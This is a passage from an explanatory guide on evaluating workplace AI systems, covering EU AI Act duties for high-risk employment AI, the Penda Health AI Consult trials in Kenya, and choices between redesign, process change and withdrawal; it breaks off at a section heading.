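The EU's AI Act will make parts of this routine a legal duty for organisations that use *high-risk* AI systems. At work, these are mainly systems that help to recruit staff, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to individual behaviour, or monitor and evaluate performance. According to the National Law Review, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for AI used in employment, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same date.

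The European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces the duties in full. From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk system must:

- tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using it at work;
- follow the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor how the system operates;
- suspend it, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
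- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them under EU financial services law.

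The Act will cover a private employer's system that was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Employers with older systems therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to record every update.

The company that supplies a high-risk system has its own duty to report serious incidents. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify workplace systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so the duty probably has little effect on those systems before then.

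Employers also need to check national law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a clause that lets EU countries keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, or allow collective agreements containing such rules.

### Keep monitoring from becoming surveillance

The insurer could create a high-risk system by using the invented assistant's logs to manage its staff, though employees' use of the assistant would not alone make it high-risk. On its *Employment* page, the European Commission gives the example of a high-risk AI system that a law firm uses to score associates on how fast they finish work and answer emails, and to assign cases based on those scores. The Commission does not treat a courier company's parcel-tracking system as high-risk, because the system is used to detect delivery problems and monitors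 workers only incidentally.

The claims office's log is like the parcel system as long as evaluators use it to find faults in the assistant. If an AI system used the same log to rank handlers and give the fastest ones the best claims, that system would be much more like the law firm's. The boundary may still move, because the Commission published its classification guidelines as drafts in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

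Surveillance can also distort the evaluation. Handlers who think a manager is timing their checks can leave a draft open while they make coffee. In the experiment by Almog and colleagues, expecting an AI judge changed how people worked. The employer may therefore measure the effect of being watched along with the effect of the assistant.

Individual scores would also be unreliable. A handler in the invented office decides 70 claims a week, so at a 4% reopening rate, about three of them will be reopened. Even if all 240 handlers were equally good, about 15 would have six or more reopened in a given week by chance, and a manager who called them in for a talk would mostly be punishing them for bad luck.

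The insurer can avoid most of this by deciding what each piece of data is for before collecting it. It does not need keystrokes or screenshots to count corrected drafts. Evaluators can replace names with codes, report figures only for groups of at least three teams, and keep the key to the codes away from line managers. After the 60 days, once they have matched decisions to reopened claims, they can delete the codes and keep the totals, unless the law requires the insurer to keep the logs longer. Workers' representatives should be able to see what the insurer collects and object to it.

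The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons. An EU employer worried about fatigue therefore generally can't use software that infers stress from the phone team's voices. A short questionnaire about workload is less intrusive and lets people decide what to reveal.

The insurer can't promise that nobody will look up a handler's name, because an investigator may need to ask the handler what happened if a customer has suffered serious harm. The insurer should write down beforehand which events allow a lookup, who can approve it and how the handler will find out. Otherwise, a manager could use any reopened claim as an excuse to search someone's records.

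## Find out why an introduction failed

A comparison can show that an AI system has not produced its intended result, but not what to change. If measured handling time in the invented claims office does not fall, the assistant may write poor drafts, handlers may ignore good ones, or the office may have measured too few claims to detect a real gain. A manager who guesses the wrong cause could pay for a better model when the problem is that handlers don't open the drafts.

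### Theory failure and implementation failure

Evaluators of social programmes had this problem long before AI. In *Evaluative Research* (1967), the American sociologist Edward Suchman separated failures of a programme's theory from failures to carry out the programme. Carol Weiss, in *Evaluation Research* (1972), described the two as breaks at different points in a chain. A programme should start some process, such as careful checking, and the process should lead to the result. In an implementation failure the process never starts, while in a theory failure it starts but does not lead to the result.

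Huey-tsyh Chen's *Theory-Driven Evaluations* (1990) divided the theory into two claims. The *action theory* is that the programme will change a particular thing, and the *conceptual theory* is that this change will improve the outcome. Suppose every handler in the invented office uses the assistant as planned. If checking a draft takes as long as writing a decision used to, handling time doesn't fall and the action theory is wrong. The conceptual theory is wrong if handling time falls but customers wait just as long because another team is slow to pay them.

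The boundary between a bad plan and bad execution is less clear in practice than in these definitions. If a plan relies on busy people to press a button when they need help and they don't, a manager can call that an implementation failure and order more training. But the assumption that people would press the button was part of the theory. It seems reasonable to treat low use as an implementation failure at first, and as evidence against the theory if it continues after a serious attempt to fix the problem.

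### Six questions to ask in order

An evaluator can look for the cause of a failure by first checking the measurement, then checking each step from the AI system to the outcome. This order saves work, because there is no point in looking for a fault before confirming that the result is bad, and nobody can tell whether advice helps if nobody has read it.

| Question | Evidence needed | What a bad answer points to |
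|---|---|---|
| Was the result measured well enough to see? | The confidence interval; whether the groups were alike; whether follow-up was long enough | A larger or longer comparison, or a better measure |
| Was the system used? | Logs of the share of suitable cases, by team and week; interviews with people who don't use it | Fewer steps, faster responses, training |
| Were its outputs good in this setting? | Experts' ratings of a random sample, checked against local rules and the facts of the case | A different model, instructions or alert thresholds |
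| Did people act on them? | What changed after the advice appeared, with good and bad advice counted separately | More time or authority to act, coaching, fewer trivial alerts |
| Did acting change the outcome? | Outcomes in a comparison group; records of what happened at later steps | Repairs to a later step, or a different idea |
| Did a side-effect cancel the gain? | Balancing measures, including other teams' workloads | Removing the cause of the harm, or withdrawal |

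Several links can be weak at once, and their success rates multiply. Suppose that 100 claims a day in the invented office lack a document that would change the decision. Handlers use the assistant on 60% of these claims, it flags the missing document in 90% of those, handlers act on 40% of its correct warnings, and acting leads to the right decision 80% of the time. The assistant then corrects about 17 of the 100 claims (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17). A model that flagged every missing document would raise this only to 19, whereas persuading handlers to act on 80% of the correct warnings would raise it to 35.

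The shares also affect one another. Handlers who see many wrong warnings will probably stop acting on the right ones, so improving the model might eventually help more than we would expect from the sum.

### AI Consult, version 1: clinicians had to ask

Researchers have studied AI Consult, an assistant for clinicians in Kenya, in enough detail that all six questions can be applied to it. Penda Health, the company that uses it, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

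Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. A clinician who wanted a second opinion pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a type of feedback, and received an OpenAI language model's comments on the notes. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that uptake was limited because clinicians had to ask for help, which interrupted the visit.

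Clinicians used the assistant in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%) over eight months, according to the logs in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026). Use rose from 4% of visits at the start to 47% at the end. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed this rise, and one who stopped after two months would have concluded that clinicians didn't want the assistant.

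Use also varied between clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report that in September 2024 clinicians used the system in 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another. All the clinics had the same software, so the software alone can't explain the gap. Differences in patients, internet connections or local managers might explain it.

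Interviews with 42 staff help explain why people did not ask the assistant. Some clinicians used it only for difficult cases, or to confirm what they already thought. Others mentioned slow internet connections, or advice to prescribe drugs that were not available in Kenya. Obong’o and colleagues note that any system that waits for a request has a basic weakness, because people who are confident but wrong won't ask. More training might have led to more requests, but not in those cases.

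### Whether version 1 gave good advice

Clinicians rated 31% of the assistant's answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. An evaluator should give these ratings little weight, because clinicians who already disliked the assistant could choose not to rate its answers, and a clinician who doesn't recognise a mistake won't mark the answer down.

Penda's own quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. Agweyu and colleagues then had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 answers, and the panel judged that 115 (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations. At that rate, Penda's audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups probably applied different standards. The panel's count included answers that endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 cases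 in the most serious category. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

Most of the advice was good, but in 62% of the reviewed cases, clinicians changed nothing in the notes after reading it. According to the logs, clinicians used the assistant in 47% of consultations from July to September. Together, these figures suggest that it led them to change the notes in only about 18% of consultations. The estimate is rough because the panel reviewed only the longest type of answer, which clinicians may have requested for their harder cases.

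Agweyu and colleagues also report that clinicians acted, fully or in part, on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. If clinicians can't tell good advice from bad, persuading them to follow more of it will also lead them to act on more harmful advice. However, part of the gap may come from how the reviewers counted. When the assistant endorsed a mistake already in the notes, the clinician could "follow" the harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing something.

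Version 1 failed mainly because clinicians often didn't use it or didn't act on its advice. Penda had not yet fairly tested whether a second opinion prevents mistakes, because most patients never received the benefit of one.

### Version 2: clinicians could ignore the alerts

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version of the assistant that ran in the background of every visit. Whenever a clinician finished part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the assistant checked it and returned a colour. Green meant no concerns. Yellow meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they did not have to follow the advice.

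*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from the end of January to mid-April. For the comparison group, the assistant ran in *shadow mode*, checking the notes and logging its alerts without showing them, so Penda could see what those clinicians would have been told.

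Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved. The assistant now ran on every visit, but in the first weeks this share was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see its warnings and for those who could not.

Penda's quality team then read the red alerts and found that most were sound, so bad advice was an unlikely cause. Staff also shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that when many clinicians used the assistant at once, its answers often came too late. Testing had missed this delay. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so the warning appeared when the patient might already have the wrong medicine.

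A death during this period shows why an evaluator needs to know whether an alert reached anyone. An infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the assistant produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. The child died, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because they did not yet appear reliably and the software did not record acknowledgements. Training might be the remedy if the clinician saw the alerts and disagreed, but it would not have helped if they never appeared.

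### How much of the improvement came from coaching

In February, Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and removed from the alerts any requests for tests the clinics did not offer. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Managers told each clinician how many red alerts they had left unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, and publicly recognised those who used the assistant well. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

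Korom and colleagues present this as evidence that the coaching worked. It probably helped, but the technical repairs were made only weeks before it, and the clinicians had also had a month to get used to the assistant. Comparing the two groups doesn't separate these causes, because the comparison group received neither visible alerts nor coaching. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have needed to repair the software first and then coach a randomly chosen half of the users.

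Doctors who rated the notes found a similar improvement. In the first month, clinicians with the assistant made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the comparison group (95% confidence interval: 11.1% fewer to 3.0% more). In the following seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer (6.8% to 18.3%). If the two periods are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The assistant's apparent effect on errors in ordering tests was slightly smaller after the coaching began.

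Averages also hide differences in how clinicians responded to the coaching. The tenth of clinicians who resolved their alerts most reliably ended up leaving almost none unresolved. But those who left the most unresolved got worse again towards the end of the coaching period, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest. More of the same coaching might not help them much.

### Whether a resolved alert meant better care

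A clinician can turn an alert green by correcting a prescription or by adding a sentence to the notes. Once managers rank people by unresolved alerts, some will learn to write whatever turns the alerts green. By the end of the rollout, notes were about 600 characters long with the assistant and 490 without it. The measured fall in treatment errors was 19% to 22% when language models rated the notes, compared with 13% when doctors did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have adapted their notes to suit a language model.

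The alerts did have some connection with quality. Doctors who could not see the alerts found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54% of those ending in yellow and 34% of those ending in green. Diagnosis and history-taking showed the same pattern. For decisions about tests, though, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour, so clearing those alerts was not a useful target. An employer can make the same check before setting a target based on any alert.

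Shadow mode also made it possible to compare only the visits that triggered an alert, whether or not the clinician saw it. Many visits had nothing for the assistant to correct, and including them dilutes its effect. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors across all visits, but 31.5% fewer in visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis. Comparing clinicians who followed an alert with those who ignored it would be less reliable, because clinicians may follow advice mostly in easy cases.

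However, patients in the assistant group did not clearly do better. When Penda phoned about a week later, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. The published reductions imply that doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the assistant and 49% with it. If about half of visits contained a treatment error and about 96% of the patients who answered felt better within days, most of those errors can't have had much effect on short-term recovery.

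Patients who received medicines that the doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Perhaps people who leave with an antibiotic feel that someone has dealt with their problem. If an evaluator treated visits to other clinics as a sign of bad care, an assistant that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could look harmful.

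OpenAI paid for the 2025 study and took part in the analysis, and many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The results are more credible because assignment was random and the raters didn't know which clinicians had the assistant, but the findings needed an independent test with patients' outcomes as the main measure.

### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that test. From April to July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 52 officers to work with version 2 and 51 without it. They phoned the patients three and 14 days later. A panel of doctors who did not know which group each patient was in then decided who had suffered *treatment failure*, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing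 unplanned hospital or emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating from the panel were about 1.7 times as high with the assistant, for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the assistant group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

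### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw percentages suggest the assistant made failure slightly more common, while the adjusted figure suggests it prevented almost a quarter of failures. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics.

The researchers randomised clinical officers, and each clinic had only a handful, so by chance the two groups had very different proportions of patients from some clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the assistant group and 9% in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures even if the assistant has no effect.

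Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result. The assistant prevents a quarter of failures at both.

| Invented clinic | Failures without the assistant | Failures with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 72 of 2,400 (3%) |
| Healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The combined row makes the assistant look harmful because most of the patients whose clinicians used it were at the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Adjusting for the clinic essentially compares clinicians who work in the same place, so the adjusted figure is a better estimate of AI Consult's effect.

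It is still an uncertain guide. The trial recorded 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, and one clinic had only 24 patients in the comparison group. The estimates favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the assistant group and 29 in the comparison group. Each group had only about 100 failures, so the result could change if many of the missing patients had become more ill. Assigning equal numbers of officers to each group within every clinic, as Penda had done in its own rollout, would have avoided most of the imbalance.

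### What the interval leaves open

An interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If the trial's patients were typical, that would mean 2,000 fewer failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more.

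The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, because the researchers chose its size by assuming that the assistant would halve the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take more than three times as many patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gives a higher figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. According to the trial's published report, detecting modest changes in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients.

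The trial ruled out a large harm to short-term recovery but could not distinguish a worthwhile benefit from none. Someone who read "no significant difference" as "AI Consult doesn't work" might withdraw a system that prevents thousands of failures a year. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, so if it prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8 in model fees, excluding software, support and staff time.

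Fourteen days is also too short to detect some benefits. Better treatment of high blood pressure or diabetes, for example, can take years to affect a patient's health.

### Advice, action and what happened to patients

Low use was not an obvious problem in the trial, since the assistant ran automatically. But the groups may have differed less in their experience with the assistant than it appears. Penda's own rollout ended on 18 April and the trial began on 22 April. If the trial drew on largely the same staff, many officers in the comparison group had recently spent 11 weeks with the assistant. During that rollout, the share of visits in which users triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid some mistakes. They could have carried those habits into the trial.

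Poor advice was not an obvious cause either. The panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral. But safe advice is not always useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they are seldom wrong.

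The next step, acting on the advice, looks weaker. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. They therefore did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 pieces of advice that the panel approved. The panel considered 71.6% of clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so its result reflects what the assistant does in ordinary use, not what it might do with intensive coaching.

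These figures alone don't prove that clinicians should have followed the recommendations more often. The clinicians may have seen something in the patient that wasn't in the notes the panel read. When they followed only part of a recommendation, it may have been the part that mattered. An evaluator could settle some of these cases by asking the clinicians soon after the visit why they left out part of the advice.

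A study in Nigeria gives a stronger reason to be cautious about judging care from notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient and rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

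Laboratory tests supported the doctors at the clinic. The model's feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. The health workers did not detect significantly more illness. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them. Health workers accepted about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that agreed with the doctor.

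The Nigerian study can't show that AI Consult's advice was poor, because it used a prototype, less highly trained staff and different instructions, and the health workers did not treat the patients. It does show that a plan can look better to someone reading the notes without being better for the patient. In Kenya, too, notes got higher ratings without any detectable improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, though some of those comparisons involved very few patients.

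### When the trouble lies further along

Sometimes people act on good advice, but the benefit is lost at a later step. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians assessed adults for risk of type 2 diabetes and found about half to be at risk, but tested only 5.1% of those at-risk adults in the assistant group and 5.8% in the comparison group. A model better at spotting risk would not help much while about 19 in 20 at-risk adults went untested. The remedy might be cheaper tests or a nurse who arranges them, depending on why the tests didn't happen.

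There was a similar drop for high blood pressure. Clinicians started treatment for 23 of 132 newly diagnosed patients (17%) in the assistant group and 36 of 153 (24%) in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of these patients may not have needed medicine immediately, so an evaluator would have to check the records before calling the lack of treatment a fault. But treatment rates were low in both groups, so it seems sensible to look at what happens after diagnosis before changing the assistant.

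### Possible side-effects

Extra time was the clearest candidate for what went wrong in the 2025 rollout. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it. In seven hours of consultations, a clinician could see about 32 patients without the assistant and 26 with it, so although the notes were better, other patients might have waited longer. In the 2026 trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, although visits tended to be slightly longer with the assistant. Faster software and greater familiarity may explain the change, or the two studies may have measured time differently. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

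The diabetes figures also suggest a possible harm. Clinicians with the assistant judged 50% of the adults they assessed to be at risk, compared with 54% in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the assistant recognised that some of these patients already had diabetes, which would move them out of the at-risk category. But almost the same number of patients were diagnosed with diabetes in each group, 32 with the assistant and 33 without it. Unless those counts leave out people with an existing diagnosis, they give the explanation little support.

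The effect could also be a false alarm, because the researchers compared many secondary results without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If it is real, about 135 fewer people were identified as at risk, which at the usual testing rate would have meant only about seven fewer diabetes tests. The effect could matter much more in a clinic that tested everyone it identified. Someone could investigate with little effort by reviewing the records of patients with obvious risk factors whom clinicians did not identify, and checking what the assistant had told the clinicians.

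Serious harm was too rare for a reliable comparison between the two groups. Fourteen patients in the assistant group and 17 in the comparison group died or went into hospital, and the adjusted interval for the assistant group's odds runs from 70% lower to 94% higher. Independent reviewers found no case that the assistant had caused, which is reassuring about the cases they examined. However, the researchers warn that this does not establish that the two kinds of care are equally safe, because they had not set a harm limit in advance.

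None of this looks large enough to have cancelled a substantial benefit. The most likely weak points are turning sound advice into action and turning a better-looking plan into better health for the patient. In Chen's terms, the evidence supports part of the action theory, because the assistant changed what clinicians wrote, but it doesn't settle whether the conceptual theory is right.

A future trial could separate the two more clearly by running the assistant in shadow mode for the comparison group and comparing only patients whose notes triggered a red alert. Suppose alerts appear in 40% of visits and the assistant prevents 30% of the failures in those visits. If failures are equally common in the other visits, total failures fall by 12%, and a trial that counts all patients could easily miss that drop. The comparison would still be imperfect, because clinicians who see the alerts learn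 to avoid triggering them, so the visits that still trigger one may be the harder cases.

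## Choose between redesign, process change and withdrawal

Once an organisation knows where an AI system's benefit disappears, it still has to decide what to do about it. If claims handlers ignore an AI assistant's sound warnings, the insurer could rewrite the warnings, coach the handlers, keep the assistant for simple claims or switch it off. A *redesign* changes the AI system's model, instructions, thresholds or interface. A *process change* alters the work around the system, such as roles, steps, training, staffing, targets or incentives. Specialists disagree about where to start.

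### Fit the system to the worker

Human-factors specialists, who study how people interact with equipment, would generally change the system before retraining the person. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) ranks remedies largely by how little they rely on people remembering what to do. In one example, a patient slides off a chair in the shower. The toolkit rates retraining the nurses as a weaker action, giving them extra help as intermediate, and providing a chair with secure straps as stronger.

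Warnings and double checks are both in the weakest group, so an assistant that depends on a handler to catch its mistakes has weak protection. Removing unnecessary steps from a process ranks higher than changing software or adding staff, which are both intermediate. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool* adds that stronger remedies are often harder to engineer.

*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* objects that such rankings are based on a remedy's type and ignore its quality. "Training", for example, can mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation. The toolkit partly allows for this by rating simulation with regular refreshers as intermediate. An employer can use the ranking to decide which remedies to consider first, but not as evidence that they will work. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* recommends finding out why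 previous training failed before ordering more.

The case for redesign is strongest when capable people in different teams make the same mistake, when they keep making it after good training, or when observers see warnings arrive too late to use.

### Reorganise the work

Many management researchers expect the largest gains to come from reorganising work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) cites the economist Paul David's study of factories that replaced steam with electricity. The larger gains came only after firms redesigned production, which took decades. Trying a new digital workflow costs much less than rebuilding a factory, so offices may adjust faster.

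*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, all the firms received technical training and access to leading AI models. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The first group found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

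This is good evidence that access to AI and technical training are not enough. The evidence is weaker for an established insurer, because a startup has few routines to undo, and the largest revenue gains went to a minority of firms. None of those measures would reveal overworked staff or badly served customers.

Reorganisation can also remove useful practices. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* found that US manufacturers lost productivity at first when they adopted industrial AI. Among older plants, about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured ways of managing production.

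MIT Sloan Management Review describes 15 AI tools at Duke Health, a US hospital group. One was supposed to keep certain heart-attack patients out of intensive care when they didn't need it. Three weeks after launch, it had failed. Emergency doctors had to enter extra data, while the intensive care unit benefited.

Duke's teams combined remedies for some later tools. When family doctors were receiving too many alerts, Duke created a post for a clinician to check the kidney-disease tool's alerts for more than 50,000 patients before the doctors did. For a tool that identified low-risk blood clots in the lung, the team worked to make follow-up appointments easier to arrange and persuaded hospital leaders to change how they measured emergency doctors' performance. The researchers concentrated on tools that succeeded, so their account can't show how often the same methods fail.

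Process change looks more promising when teams with identical software get very different results, or when one task gets faster and work piles up at the next. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) advises employers to examine who does each task, how work passes between people and who has the right to decide.

### AI Failure Loops

Critics argue that employers often misdiagnose the failure because they underestimate the workers. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examines three US occupations that employ mostly women: social work, home health care and school teaching. It describes six problems that reinforce each other. Designers misunderstand the workers' expertise, put managers' needs first and leave workers out of the design. Evaluators choose measures that favour the AI system, employers force workers to use it, and workers get the blame when it fails.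 That blame makes their expertise look even less valuable to the next designer.

In the social-work case, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives reports of possible child mistreatment a risk score from 1 to 20. It predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. But the law requires the workers who screen these reports to judge *immediate* risk, so a worker could do the job correctly and still disagree with the score. Workers were expected not to disagree with the score too often, and some feared for their jobs if they did. The developers asked for workers' views only after building the model, and one worker said of the feedback process, "The input does not feel like a two-way street."

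Home health aides help elderly and disabled people with washing, meals and other daily needs. A 2022 review found only nine studies of technology to support them, and in seven the aides were one of several groups of users. Care robots might have eased the aides' work, but they sometimes added the tasks of operating and maintaining a robot. *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop* warns of a similar problem for nursing assistants, who may have to check their notes instead of writing them when software does the writing.

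Some AI tutoring systems let each pupil move at a different pace, but teachers had to keep the class roughly together for discussion. Some teachers eventually abandoned the software. Developers and school districts often attribute such failures to teachers' lack of skill or interest.

Doctors and judges have also been given poor AI tools, but they could ignore them. Kawakami and colleagues argue that when doctors refused to use the tools, developers had a reason to consult them. The comparison is informal, and the researchers chose occupations they already knew, so the study does not show how common these loops are. It does suggest that any employer can check workers' overrides by having reviewers judge a sample of those cases without knowing what the system advised. Retraining workers to comply would do harm if they were usually right, but coaching is reasonable if they were usually wrong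 and had a real part in the design.

### Compare the remedies

The table gives rough judgements for an office system. Costs and times vary with the supplier's contract and the number of staff.

| Remedy | Cost and speed | Reversibility | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit instructions or thresholds | Low; days or weeks | Easy if the employer keeps the old version | Technical staff, who must retest it |
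| Replace the model or interface | High; often months | Harder after a new contract | Technical staff; workers who must relearn it |
| Train or coach | Moderate; weeks, then refreshers | Easy to stop, but the benefit may fade | Workers and the colleagues who coach them |
| Change roles, staffing or targets | Moderate to high; weeks or months | Hard once people have changed jobs | Whoever takes on the new work |
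| Restrict the system to some tasks | Low; days | Easy | Workers who do the remaining tasks unaided |
| Withdraw the system | Saves fees but loses the benefits; quick only with a fallback | Hard once contracts and connections end | Workers out of practice; customers who wait |

Employers may overlook the option of restricting a system's use because it looks like partial failure. Suppose the reopening rate at the invented office has risen from 4% to 6%, which reduces the assistant's net saving after rework to 2.7 minutes per claim. The office then separates simple claims from complex ones.

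| Invented claims | Share of claims | Handling time saved | Reopened before and after | Net saving after rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 4.0 minutes | 3% and 3.5% | 3.55 minutes |
| Complex | 20% | 6.5 minutes | 8% and 16% | −0.7 minutes |

The assistant saves the most handling time on complex claims, but the rework on those claims takes more time than the assistant saves. If the office uses it only on simple claims, the average net saving rises slightly, to 2.84 minutes, and the reopening rate falls to 4.4%. Yet handling time falls by only 10.7%, so a manager with a 15% target would have a reason to reject the better option. The restriction also works only if the office can tell which claims are simple before anyone works on them.

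### When to withdraw

Yeow (2026), in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, follows a chatbot from a successful pilot to withdrawal. The chatbot, given the pseudonym ChatAI, helped staff at a large Southeast Asian hospital find rosters, drug information and guidelines. In the emergency department's pilot, it cut the time to find a roster from 2–3 minutes to 5–10 seconds.

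The hospital introduced ChatAI more widely in December 2023, with 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff. Senior doctors got them first, but many already had the same information on their office computers. The project team then gave licences to junior doctors and nurses, who moved around more, and the team also loaded material that these staff needed. Activations and queries rose fourfold.

That process change worked, but the hospital still closed the system. An outside agency began to vet every data upload, which caused delays. In about July 2024 the hospital adopted a new roster app that could not connect to ChatAI, so the chatbot no longer had the current version of its most popular content. Some departments also moved to a shared folder system that did much the same job. The project team compared the costs and benefits, found that staff used ChatAI too little and recommended closing it. Hospital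 managers agreed, and ChatAI shut down on 28 February 2025.

Withdrawal made sense because more coaching would not have restored the roster data, no repair was available, and staff had alternatives. It would have been harder to justify in the first months, when the only problem was that the wrong people had the licences.

Kirchhoff and colleagues include withdrawal criteria and fallback procedures among the safeguards for medical AI. An employer should write both before launch. The invented insurer might decide to withdraw the assistant if reopenings are still above the 5% limit three months after a serious attempt to fix it. A deadline matters because managers can always say that the gains are still to come. They may be right, since early adopters of industrial AI that survived later grew faster, but looking only at survivors makes the gains from adoption look larger than they were.

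Withdrawal also has side effects. If handlers have become slower without the assistant, the office should remove it from a few teams at a time and watch the queue. If the harm is severe, the office should switch the assistant off immediately and accept the backlog.

### Test the remedies together

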